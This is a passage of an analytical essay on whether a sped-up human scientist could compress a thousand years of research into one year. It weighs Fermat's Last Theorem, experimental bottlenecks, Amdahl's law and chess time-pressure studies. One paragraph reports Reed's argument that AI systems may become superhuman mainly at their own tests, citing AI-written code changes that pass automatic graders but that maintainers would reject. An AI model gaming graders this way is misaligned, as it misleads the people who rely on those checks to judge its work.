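| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Around 1980 | Gives Wiles's argument its starting point |
| Frey curve | 1980s | Turns a solution of Fermat's equation into a curve |
| Ribet's theorem | 1980s | Shows that a modular Frey curve leads to a contradiction |
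| Modularity lifting, by Wiles and Richard Taylor | 1990s | Shows that the Frey curve is modular |

At 1,000 times normal speed, the scientist would experience 358 years in about 131 days, leaving almost two-thirds of the calendar year. But many mathematicians lived at the same time during those 358 years, so the calculation doesn't account for how much work was done.

One way to estimate the work is by the page. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the computer-checked version covers thousands of pages of mathematical literature. Take 5,000 as a round figure. Wiles's own paper had 129 pages and took him about eight years, including the repair of a serious gap, which is a rate of 16 pages a year. At that rate, 5,000 pages would take one person

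5,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 310 years.

Counting theorems gives a similar estimate. According to Anthropic, the checked proof uses 29,511 theorems beyond those in the standard library, and someone who proved one a week would need about 570 years. That figure could be too high, because many of the theorems are small steps that a person would skip, or too low, because the library already contains a lot of mathematics that Fermat lacked.

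Both estimates fit inside a thousand years, but both assume a mathematician who works as well as Wiles in every branch of the subject and always knows which branch to develop. Wiles's rate accounts for his dead ends, but not for the theories that other people developed and this proof never used. In a thousand years at 16 pages a year, the scientist could write 16,000 pages, or about two useless ones for every useful one. That isn't many for someone who starts in 1637 without knowing that modular forms are relevant. The mathematicians who first studied them were mostly pursuing other questions. A civilisation can have thousands of people with other interests, but a single mind working only on Fermat's equation might never have studied modular forms.

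The starting date matters a great deal. A sped-up Wiles who began in 1986, after Ribet's result, would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about three days. Nobody knows whether quantum gravity is now about as close to a solution as Fermat's theorem was in 1986 or in 1637.

### Four assumptions about the mind

All these estimates depend on a mathematician staying as good as Wiles for centuries. More generally, the scientist's supporters must assume that the mind keeps learning without levelling off, forms new concepts, catches its own errors without outside critics, and doesn't grow rigid with subjective age. Opponents can accept that humans have domain-general ability and still reject any of these assumptions.

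The two sides disagree about whether learning levels off. Supporters assume that each thing learned makes further learning possible, for as long as the thinker keeps going. Opponents think general ability is fixed and limits what a mind can learn, so that after some point more study brings only fluency. Vinge partly agrees with each side. He thought that a mind could live indefinitely only if it grew, and that after enough growth it would have little in common with its original self. If so, the scientist might succeed only by becoming a different kind of thinker, and the success would not show what an unchanged human mind can do.

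Deutsch and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about the assumption about new concepts. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain things includes the ability to create whatever concepts an explanation needs. Yudkowsky prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, rather than calling us simply general. A chimpanzee cannot represent the number thirty-seven, and he sees no reason to think humans have crossed the last such threshold. The Fermat example partly supports Deutsch, because human brains produced every concept in the table. But no one brain produced them all, and a mind that could have invented Galois theory might not have been able to invent the Frey curve.

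Errors are a more practical worry, because one false step can invalidate a long chain of reasoning. If one theorem in a thousand were false, a proof with 29,511 theorems would contain about thirty false ones. Mathematicians working alone have a poor record of avoiding errors. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic's announcement of the checked proof, reports that people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year after a large prize was offered in 1908. Wiles presented a flawed proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed the gap, and Wiles needed a year to close it, at first alone and then with Taylor. Without a reviewer, a faster-thinking Wiles might have spent centuries building on the mistake.

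Opponents can add that noticing one's own mistakes is part of ability, so a faster thinker would be no better at it. Bostrom's poodles get around this problem by voting, but voting works only because they make mistakes at different times. By contrast, a scientist who rereads a proof may well overlook the same gap again.

The supporters have some recent evidence. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the checked proof in eleven days. This did not test discovery, since, as Buzzard notes on Xena, the work follows the early literature and adds nothing to the mathematics. But the agents did catch errors. By Anthropic's account, they usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, and found several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second agreed and dropped its planned route. The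 agents were copies of the same model, which suggests that a fresh look can find a mistake even when the reviewer has the same abilities as the author. They also had Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. A mathematician working in seclusion could use Lean, but no such program exists for checking whether a theory of physics is true of the world.

The remaining question is whether the mind would wear out with age. Vinge guessed that a mind would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Elsewhere in the essay he guessed that a mind running a million times faster than its captors would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. The two guesses are too far apart for either to deserve much weight, but the scientist would have time to finish under both.

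The economist Robin Hanson is less optimistic in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy of brain emulations, or ems, that typically run at 1,000 times human speed, as the scientist does. Most of them work at a subjective age of 50 or more, near their peak. But Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to particular surroundings, become inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. If that means 300 years, the scientist would reach that point after 110 days, before the 358th year of the Fermat example. An em that can no longer compete may still be able to do good work, though, and the scientist has no rivals. Ordinary scientific careers provide evidence about only the first few decades.

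Hanson's ems also suggest a remedy for rigidity, because they can store copies of themselves and run them later. The scientist could save a copy at the age of forty, work for a century, and then give the copy the notebooks. Each new copy would start with a flexible mind and a larger library, but would lack whatever its predecessor did not write down. It could also review the earlier work without having spent a century defending the same ideas. The lone thinker would in effect become a group of researchers, although they would all share the habits and blind spots of the same forty-year-old.

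## The case that research waits for experiments, not for thought

Saved copies and good notebooks might keep the scientist's mind flexible for a thousand years, but they cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Recent large trials of Alzheimer's drugs followed patients for about 18 months, which would seem like 1,500 years to the scientist. Even if the scientist began the year with a perfect drug designed, a trial of that length would still be running when the year ended.

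Critics such as Kevin Kelly build their objection on waits like this one, and leave aside how clever a fast mind could become.

### Kelly's thinkism

Kelly named this objection in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He accepts that people can probably build a machine smarter than themselves. He imagines one appearing on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and says "not much" happens the next day.

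Kelly was replying to a scenario in which the machine takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He traces the mistake to a claim in an essay from the Singularity Institute, a group that Yudkowsky co-founded, that even humans could probably solve the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it", which is how long the scientist in the thought experiment has.

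Kelly answers that nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the answer isn't there. Finding it will take many experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Particle physicists have to build enormous machines, and Kelly writes that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new. He concludes that thinking is only part of science, and maybe a small part. In a shorter post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistence sometimes beats brilliance, because the winner is whoever keeps repeating the experiment until it works.

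One response is to simulate the cell and speed up the simulation. In a longer essay in 2017, Kelly replied that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. That is probably true of a complete model, but useful models are rarely complete. Astronomers can compute centuries of planetary motion in seconds because they can ignore almost everything about a planet except its mass, position and velocity. They know what to ignore because they have checked their predictions against observations. Nobody yet knows what a model of an ageing cell can safely leave out, and finding out would take experiments, so Kelly's point holds better for biology than for astronomy.

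Kelly argues against the idea that AI will produce instant breakthroughs. He still expects it to speed up discovery significantly, and he ends the 2017 essay by admitting that he could be wrong. His examples show that some waiting is unavoidable, but they don't show how much a fast thinker could achieve in a year, because that depends on how much of the work is waiting.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a project takes one unit of time at ordinary speed. Thinking takes up a share p of that time, and everything else takes the remaining 1 − p. A mind that is k times faster finishes the thinking in p/k, while the rest takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p) + p/k, so

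speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this logic in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour. The whole trip now takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster.

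For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, the formula gives these results:

| Share of the work that is thinking | Speed-up of the whole project | Limit if thought took no time | Subjective years spent waiting, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | 999 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 | 991 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 | 910 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

If thinking makes up 90% of the work, the scientist completes about ten years of ordinary research in one calendar year. That would be remarkable, but far short of a thousand years of progress. More speed would hardly help, since a mind running at only 50 times human speed would already complete 8.5 of those ten years.

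A programmer might spend 10% of the time waiting for a compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run. If the programmer thought 1,000 times faster but the compiler ran at the same speed, a 30-second wait would feel like more than eight hours. Correcting a single typing mistake would mean waiting that long again.

But this programmer would keep working during the wait. They could write a hundred unrelated pieces of code, compile them all at once, and work on something else in the meantime, though they would have to remember what each piece was for. They could also spend a few subjective decades writing a faster compiler. Amdahl's formula allows for neither option, because it assumes that the fast worker does the same job in the same way as the slow one.

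The formula also needs a value for p, which nobody has measured well for science as a whole. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of a researcher's tasks depend on abilities other than reasoning, such as working independently and keeping a long project coherent. Many of these tasks still count as thinking in this formula, because a faster person would also do them faster, so their share of the job does not by itself imply a low p.

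*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same arithmetic with the roles reversed. It assumes that 90% of scientific labour is routine, including running assays and screening compounds, and that 10% is insight that has to come step by step. If AI speeds up only the routine part, progress can be at most ten times faster. The paper compares this limit with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 90% is an assumption. The formula also gives a tenfold limit for the sped-up scientist, but for the opposite reason, because that scientist would have plenty of time for insight and would be held back by slow assays.

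### From mathematics to particle physics

Amodei rejects both extremes. He finds it implausible that data and social factors would keep better-than-human intelligence from contributing much, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very capable people would solve much sooner. He expects the truth to be a messy mixture of the two that varies by task and field.

Mathematics has no experiments to wait for, so its p is close to 1. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would hold science back if reasoning became plentiful, and illustrates how fast such a field can now move with a public table of the largest known networks that satisfy limits on the number of links per point and the number of steps between any two points. By 7 October 2026, contributors had replaced 192 records that year, across 80 of the table's 126 entries.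 Data from earlier years are incomplete, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can both propose and test such networks.

Research in high-energy physics often has to wait for machines to be built. Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle now named after Higgs in 1964. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, first ran it in 2008 and announced the particle's discovery in 2012. Physicists who thought faster could have saved years of design work and committee meetings, but people would still have had to manufacture thousands of superconducting magnets. Astronomers are similarly limited by telescope time, and Yudkowsky remarks that doubling their speed would just make them twice as frustrated about it.

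Most of biology and medicine falls in between. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes physical tests in the natural sciences as slow, partial and in need of interpretation, whereas software can check a proof quickly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that how much each field speeds up will depend on how well it can remove such delays. For example, AI might find suitable patients for a clinical trial by reading health records, which staff now do by hand. That would shorten recruitment, but it would still take months or years to learn whether the drug worked.

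An Alzheimer's drug has to be tested in patients. For quantum gravity, the experiment may be out of reach however fast the scientist thinks, because physicists expect the strongest effects at energies roughly a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can produce. The scientist would have to find either a theory that existing observations and mathematical consistency single out, or a subtler test that people could run. If neither exists, the scientist might think for a thousand years and still be unable to choose between several excellent theories.

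### The price of an experiment in thought

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thought and experiment are partly interchangeable. A fast mind can study old observations until it finds the answer, or look for a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many crude tests at once, or combine several experiments into one and separate the results afterwards. Sometimes it can skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

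Engineers already adjust how much they think before testing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that programmers try things constantly because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, whereas the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right before launch. The balance between thinking and testing in today's laboratories reflects how much time and money each takes when people think at today's speed.

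This weakens the figures in the table, because a fast mind would choose a different balance. *Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. Suppose the scientist could achieve the same saving by thinking ten times as much. If thinking originally made up 90% of the work, the new total would be

0.1/100 + 10 × 0.9/1,000 = 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01,

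which is a speed-up of 100 instead of 10. An ordinary researcher who made the same trade would take nine times as long as before, which may be why nobody does research this way. The existence of so much experimental work today is therefore poor evidence that a fast mind would need as much.

The tenfold figure is invented, and the argument depends on it. In some fields, no amount of thought would eliminate even one experiment in a hundred. Crude tests can also mislead. In 2021 American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Doctors can measure that effect sooner than a change in memory. The drug had slowed patients' decline in only one of its two large trials, and its maker discontinued it in 2024. A faster thinker relying on amyloid scans would have learned sooner that the drug cleared amyloid, but not necessarily whether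 it helped patients.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models the part of this trade that comes from choosing better experiments. A simulated researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, a fraction r of which would lead to progress. With probability β the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of a productive choice is therefore

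β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 1 for a perfect one. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the ordinary researcher picks a productive one 19% of the time and the perfect researcher always does, so the perfect researcher needs about a fifth as many tests. This advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed tenfold (1/0.1). Each test still takes just as long. When Luuk made each test 100 times slower, to represent physical rather than digital work, the perfect researcher's total time rose from 9.4 units to 902.

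The tenfold limit follows from the choice of 0.1. If ordinary researchers choose as badly as β = 0.001, the limit is a thousandfold. Nobody knows which value suits the search for an Alzheimer's drug. The researchers in Luuk's model also cannot invent a quicker test or run several at once. But the model does show that better judgment can greatly reduce the number of experiments without shortening any of them.

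### How much old data can tell

Einstein's general theory of relativity is the most popular example of thought taking the place of experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the theory went eight years without a test against new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919 and found that the sun's gravity had bent their light. They argue that the delay blocked no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

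The eight years make sense only if they start from Einstein's 1911 paper, which predicted about half the correct bending of light. He published the finished theory in November 1915, less than four years before the 1919 eclipse. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to test the 1911 prediction during an eclipse in 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned them. An accurate measurement would have shown that the prediction was wrong. Einstein instead found the right figure by further thought.

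The history supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the main point. Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, and thinking was the slow part of the next eight years. At 1,000 times the speed, he would have needed about three days. Kelly's remark that physicists would learn nothing new without a collider is too strong, since Einstein learned something very important without any new instrument.

But the old data had taken a long time to collect. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier noticed the discrepancy in 1859, using observations that went back to 1697. If nobody had watched Mercury for those 160 years, Einstein could have written the same equations but would have had much less reason to believe them.

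Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a fast civilisation could have found a quicker test, such as observing black holes or comparing clocks on satellites. Both methods work, but finding a good black hole candidate required X-ray detectors above the atmosphere, and comparing the clocks required satellites. In 1977 American engineers launched a navigation satellite with a relativity correction that they could switch on or off. They left it off for 20 days, saw the clock run fast by nearly the predicted amount, and switched it on. The test was quick once the satellite was up, but nobody could have launched one in 1915.

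Yudkowsky makes the far bolder claim in his story *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a serious hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that inference has limits. One new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and data uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he argues that these limits are very far above what people achieve.

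A computational physicist objects in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the video does not contain the relevant evidence. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. The camera shows only that things fall. They might fall because masses attract or because the room is inside an accelerating rocket, and a third frame or a thousandth would not help much in telling which. One reader replied that Einstein's theory might seem as simple as Newton's to a much better mathematician, and so deserve a place on the list of hypotheses from the start. That is possible, and it is all that Yudkowsky's sentence strictly requires. But an engineer or a doctor needs to know which theory on the list is right.

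*Think Twice* gives a more everyday example of learning from little data. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits. They could do this because they had seen pictures of him before. A small amount of new data is enough for someone who already has a lot of relevant knowledge, as in Einstein's case.

The article also lists inventions that people could apparently have made much earlier. The hot-air balloon is a strong example. Ancient Egyptians and Romans had cloth and fire, but the first well-known flights took place in 1783, and no missing measurement explains the delay. Other examples are weaker. The article credits wartime urgency with inventing radar and jet aircraft during the six years of the Second World War, but British engineers demonstrated radar in 1935 and a German jet flew days before the war began. It also dates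 an Indian text on smallpox to both the 8th century and 750 BC, which inflates the delay before vaccination by about 1,500 years.

The balloon example shows that existing publications may contain discoveries nobody has put together, but scientists can't use it to identify which other problems could be solved that way. DeBardeleben accepts that better reasoning will extract far more from existing evidence, but adds that no model has access to a measurement nobody has made. An Alzheimer's researcher cannot know in advance whether the missing fact is scattered through old papers or has yet to be measured in patients.

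### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky argues that researchers' time, not access to instruments, limits progress in most fields. Most laboratories close overnight so that people can sleep, which would be very wasteful if instruments were the scarce resource. In astronomy and high-energy physics, where instruments are scarce, every minute on them is booked. He concludes that in most fields, researchers who never slept would speed up the whole laboratory.

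The argument does show that instruments could be used more, but only to a limited extent. A laboratory that is open 40 hours a week could run for 168, which is 4.2 times as long, and a scientist thinking 1,000 times faster would fill the extra hours almost immediately. Some experiments also continue while the laboratory is closed. If a biologist starts a culture on Friday and examines it on Monday, the cells grow all weekend, and keeping the laboratory open would not make them grow faster.

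Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He argues that nobody has had much reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains have been the limiting factor, and that people would invest heavily in better instruments once those became the bottleneck. But he acknowledges that new sensors and robotic hands take a long time to build compared with rewriting an algorithm, so they might still limit the speed of research.

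Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing one bottleneck after another. Its planners expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion on reading human DNA, and they finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Coverage of the genome rose from about 10% to more than 90% in the roughly 15 months before the draft of June 2000, with the help of new automated sequencing machines. This was earlier than the project's final two years, when Yudkowsky and Soares say most of the work was done.

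That was a large acceleration, but the project as a whole still took 13 years instead of 15, because the fast phase could not begin until the machines had been designed, built and installed. When the project was declared complete in 2003, about 8% of the genome was still unread, mostly repetitive stretches that existing methods could not piece together. Researchers published a complete version in 2022, after a different kind of sequencing machine had become accurate enough. A fast mind could have designed both machines sooner, perhaps much sooner, but it would still have had to wait for them to be built.

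Yudkowsky's last reply is that some problems that seem to need experiments will turn out to be solvable by thought alone. He suggested in 2013 that if a machine could predict the structure of proteins by reasoning alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins about as well as many laboratory methods, and took minutes where an experimenter could take months or years. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. Protein design has advanced quickly since then, but the kind of molecular nanotechnology Yudkowsky had in mind has not followed. Kelly was right that a working device would take much more than a solution to protein folding, though he was wrong to treat a quick solution as fantasy.

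### Gwern's time chamber

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a researcher who is cut off from other people as well as from the laboratory. The chamber comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and during that day a full year passes for the two people inside.

Gwern concludes that the chamber would be surprisingly useless. The occupants can't leave early or send a message, and they have only what they carried in. If a researcher's hard drive fails, or the next step depends on one email to a colleague, the work stops for up to a year. Even a project that uses only published papers can get stuck, because authors often leave out numbers that others need. Nobody outside can point out a small but fatal mistake, or mention that another field solved the problem long ago. Bringing a group helps, but the whole group can pursue the same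 mistaken approach.

The occupants also age, so someone who went in for a few weeks of outside time and came out with a dozen PhDs would be decades older and would have spent the best years of their life in a cell. The chamber gets work done sooner for the outside world but gives the occupant no extra years, which is worth paying for when somebody needs to be first. Gwern thinks that a hedge fund might rent it, and that pure mathematicians could work there but are rarely in such a hurry.

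One of Gwern's better uses for the chamber is studying ageing in monkeys. Time inside runs faster for everything, including animals, so a twenty-year study would take twenty days. A fast mind would have more time to think, but the monkeys would still age at the usual rate. The chamber would therefore be a much better tool for Kelly's favourite problem, ageing.

Gwern then argues that a brain emulation or other AI would escape most of the chamber's disadvantages. It could use the internet, even if a page that loads in one second seemed to take six minutes. While waiting for a reply, it could switch to another project or slow itself down. It could rely on the world's power stations and chip factories instead of packing a year's supplies. It also would not age as a human body does, so it would have time to earn a dozen PhDs. Gwern suspects that people who scoff at "brains in a box" are picturing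 a person in the chamber.

Gwern is right about isolation and ageing, but Kelly's objection doesn't depend on either. The cells in Kelly's example grow just as slowly for a mind with a perfect internet connection. Gwern applies Amdahl's law to the chamber, but it applies to the emulation too. Switching between projects keeps the mind busy, which is valuable for a company with a hundred products, but it doesn't make the one result the mind is waiting for arrive any sooner.

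The scientist in the thought experiment is closer to the chamber than to Gwern's emulation. The scientist has a good library, but a colleague's next-day reply to an email takes 2.7 subjective years to arrive. Over a thousand subjective years, the lack of correction could matter as much as the lack of data. DeBardeleben cites a small piece of evidence from Pal and colleagues, who let an AI system extend a web of concepts for as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no longer any farther from its starting point, although it kept finding connections among them. One system's behaviour is weak evidence about people, but a scientist alone with a fixed library might well follow the same pattern.

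### Learning needs something to practise on

The missing data discussed so far has been about cells, stars or particles. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a thinker also needs real problems to become more able. This casts doubt on the hope that a general mind can learn whatever it lacks, since it suggests that time alone is not enough.

Reed considers a data centre full of AI researchers that improve AI with little contact with the outside world. Reed expects such a system to become superhuman at its own tests, whereas many people expect it to become superhuman at everything soon afterwards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. As a warning sign, Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept on one popular coding test.

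The argument begins with the claim that most skills require practice. Code is unusual because the written record is the work itself, so a model trained on programs learns from finished examples. For most jobs, the record contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. There is plenty of text about negotiation, but very little of it records each step of a real negotiation and its outcome.

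Reed argues that learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulated practice doesn't solve this, because whoever builds the simulator must already know what success looks like. In business or politics, success depends on the preferences of millions of people, which they reveal only by choosing. Reed has run into the same problem in *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Strategies that took Reed weeks to plan become useless within about five minutes of playing real opponents.

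The third option is to build a machine that learns quickly on the job, so it doesn't need to know everything before it leaves the data centre. Reed doubts that AI researchers could perfect such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on, which is what evolution had when it produced human learning. This is the least convincing of Reed's three replies. The machine may only need to learn somewhat better than we do, and AI companies already get many varied problems from their customers. Reed's doubt also doesn't apply to the sped-up scientist, who was born with a human ability to learn and has already used it on real problems for years.

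The rest of Reed's argument applies to some fields of research more than others. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by studying only games it played against itself. This worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. Mathematicians are in a similar position, since they can use one theorem to find others to prove and check their proofs with a proof checker. They could therefore keep getting useful practice through a thousand years of work.

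A physicist working on quantum gravity can also invent endless exercises and check whether each calculation is consistent. But the exercises can't provide practice at the most important skill, telling a true theory from an elegant false one. Physicists have developed that judgment by committing to predictions and finding out that some were wrong. In a year without new results from outside, the physicist could make thousands of predictions without learning whether any of them were right.

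## What people gain from more time to think

Chess players don't need to run experiments, because everything that decides the best move is already on the board. This makes chess a good test of whether the same mind does better with more time. Researchers can't speed up a person's thinking, but they can give players more time per move, which has nearly the same effect. Ratings measure players' strength on a single scale, and chess engines are now so much stronger than people that researchers can use them to mark every move.

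### Fast and slow chess

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) examined three samples of tournaments in blitz chess, which allows about five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of about 0.9, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time. Most of the difference between strong and weak players therefore shows within seconds, probably because strong players recognize familiar patterns.

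The correlation doesn't show that the other 95% of the time adds little, because it only compares players with one another. It would be just as high if all of them played much worse in blitz.

Chess players do play much worse when they have less time to think. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan (2025) infers how strong the play is by comparing the moves with a chess engine's. On the usual rating scale, a good club player has about 1,600 points, a master 2,200 and a world champion 2,800.

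| Type of chess | Minutes per player for 60 moves | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 5 | 575 points below standard |
| Rapid | 25 | 240 points below standard |
| Standard | 150 | Standard |

A player who is 240 rating points stronger than an opponent should score about 80%, and one who is 575 points stronger about 96%. A player with two and a half hours would therefore beat a copy of themselves limited to five minutes almost every time.

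Human chess players gain less from each doubling of their time as the time limit increases, unlike chess programs given more computation. Going from 5 minutes to 25 adds 335 points, or about 144 per doubling. Going from 25 minutes to 150 adds 240, or about 93 per doubling.

Suppose a world champion had 2,500 hours for one game, 1,000 times the standard time. If each further doubling of time added 93 rating points, the champion would gain about 925 and play at roughly 3,725. If the gains instead kept shrinking at the same rate as between blitz and standard chess, the champion would gain about 340 and reach only 3,140, and even unlimited time would add little more. The strongest engines are rated around 3,540. Regan's measurements fit both guesses, so they don't settle whether the champion would overtake the engines or stay far behind them.

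Blunders seem to depend less on time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared top grandmasters' rapid games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco with classical games between the same players. The players had less than 30 seconds a move in the rapid games and about three minutes in the classical ones. As Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, a blunder was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice. The players made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid chess and 5.02 in classical. In rapid games played blindfold, without sight of the board, they made 7.63, not reliably different from ordinary rapid play.

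Chabris and Hearst considered the effect of speed substantial, but Gobet disagreed. With less than a sixth of the time, players made only 36.5% more blunders, and he would have expected a larger increase if chess skill came mainly from searching ahead. He also pointed out that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide most top-level games. Those errors seem to matter a good deal, since Regan's figures show that a similar cut in time lowers performance by 240 points.

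Garry Kasparov lost less than that when he played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied these matches and judged his play only slightly weaker than in tournaments. The drop was about 100 points, which at the time would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth.

### Can time make up for ability?

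The psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied chess thinking in the 1940s, and one of his observations supports doubts about the sped-up scientist. In Gobet's summary, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. De Groot found that the best players concentrated on the good moves much sooner than weaker experts, without considering many more moves overall.

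Weaker chess players do gain something from thinking longer. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues gave stronger and weaker players tactical problems and used an engine to compare each player's first choice of move with their final one (*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, 2012). Both groups improved with deliberation, on both easy and hard problems. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012) presented the experiment as a reply to popular books that praise snap judgment.

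But if both groups improve, the gap between them can remain or even grow. Burns found that blitz makes players more equal, although the effect was weaker among stronger players. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld et al., 2007) also found that the better player won less reliably in faster games, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. More time therefore favours the better player. If this holds outside chess, a thousandfold speed-up would widen the gap between a brilliant scientist and a mediocre one.

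The benefit also depends on the kind of thinking a position needs. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. Working through concrete sequences of moves helps with tactics, and a hurried player has to cut that short. A scientist whose problem needs a long calculation should gain more from extra time than one who needs a better sense of which direction is promising.

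### Why the longest thinks produce the worst moves

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) found that professional chess players' faster moves were better. The study analysed more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games in which each player had at least two hours on the clock. It left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often memorize. Looking only at the time spent on each move would therefore suggest that thinking is harmful.

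Regan found the same pattern in players rated between 2,000 and 2,200 at a 2024 seniors' championship. They played at a level of about 3,235, well above any human world champion, on moves they made within ten seconds. Their level dropped to about 1,235, below an average club player, on moves that took ten to fifteen minutes. The level of children in the under-eight sections of a world championship fell from about 2,860 to 465, though with very wide margins of error.

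Regan jokes that "Thinking Is Bad For You" and adds that it is at least a bad sign. A child who recaptures a chess piece at once usually has only one sensible move, while one who thinks for ten minutes is usually in trouble. So good quick moves don't show that an eight-year-old plays like a grandmaster when hurried.

Sunde and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring how complex each position was and how much better the best move was than the second best. Faster moves were still better. But an engine cannot fully measure how hard a position is for a particular person. They explain the result with a model in which a player gathers evidence about the possible moves and stops once the evidence is clear enough. When it is clear from the start, the player moves quickly and is usually right. A player who thinks for a long time does so because the evidence stayed unclear, so the move is more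 likely to be wrong, though it may still be better than a hurried guess would have been.

Time left on the clock is a better indication of how much thinking helps than time spent on a move. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) compared both with how often players departed from an engine's choice of move. Players departed from it about nine percentage points less often when they had an extra hour left, and about two percentage points more often for each extra minute they spent on the move. In the 2022 analysis, players with more time left also made better moves when the researchers held the time spent on the move constant.

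The same caution applies to scientists. A mathematician who has failed to solve a problem in twenty years has shown that it is hard for them. Their failure is weak evidence about what another twenty years would bring, because people who find a problem easy don't spend twenty years on it.

### Reasoning tests with more time

Whether slower people do better on a test depends on the test. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) recorded how long 1,020 people in Germany, aged 16 to 65, took over computer-based tasks. Some tasks tested reading, and in others, people had to solve practical problems with software, such as finding web pages that met several conditions. An average person had about a 65% chance of success on an average reading task and 33% on an average problem.

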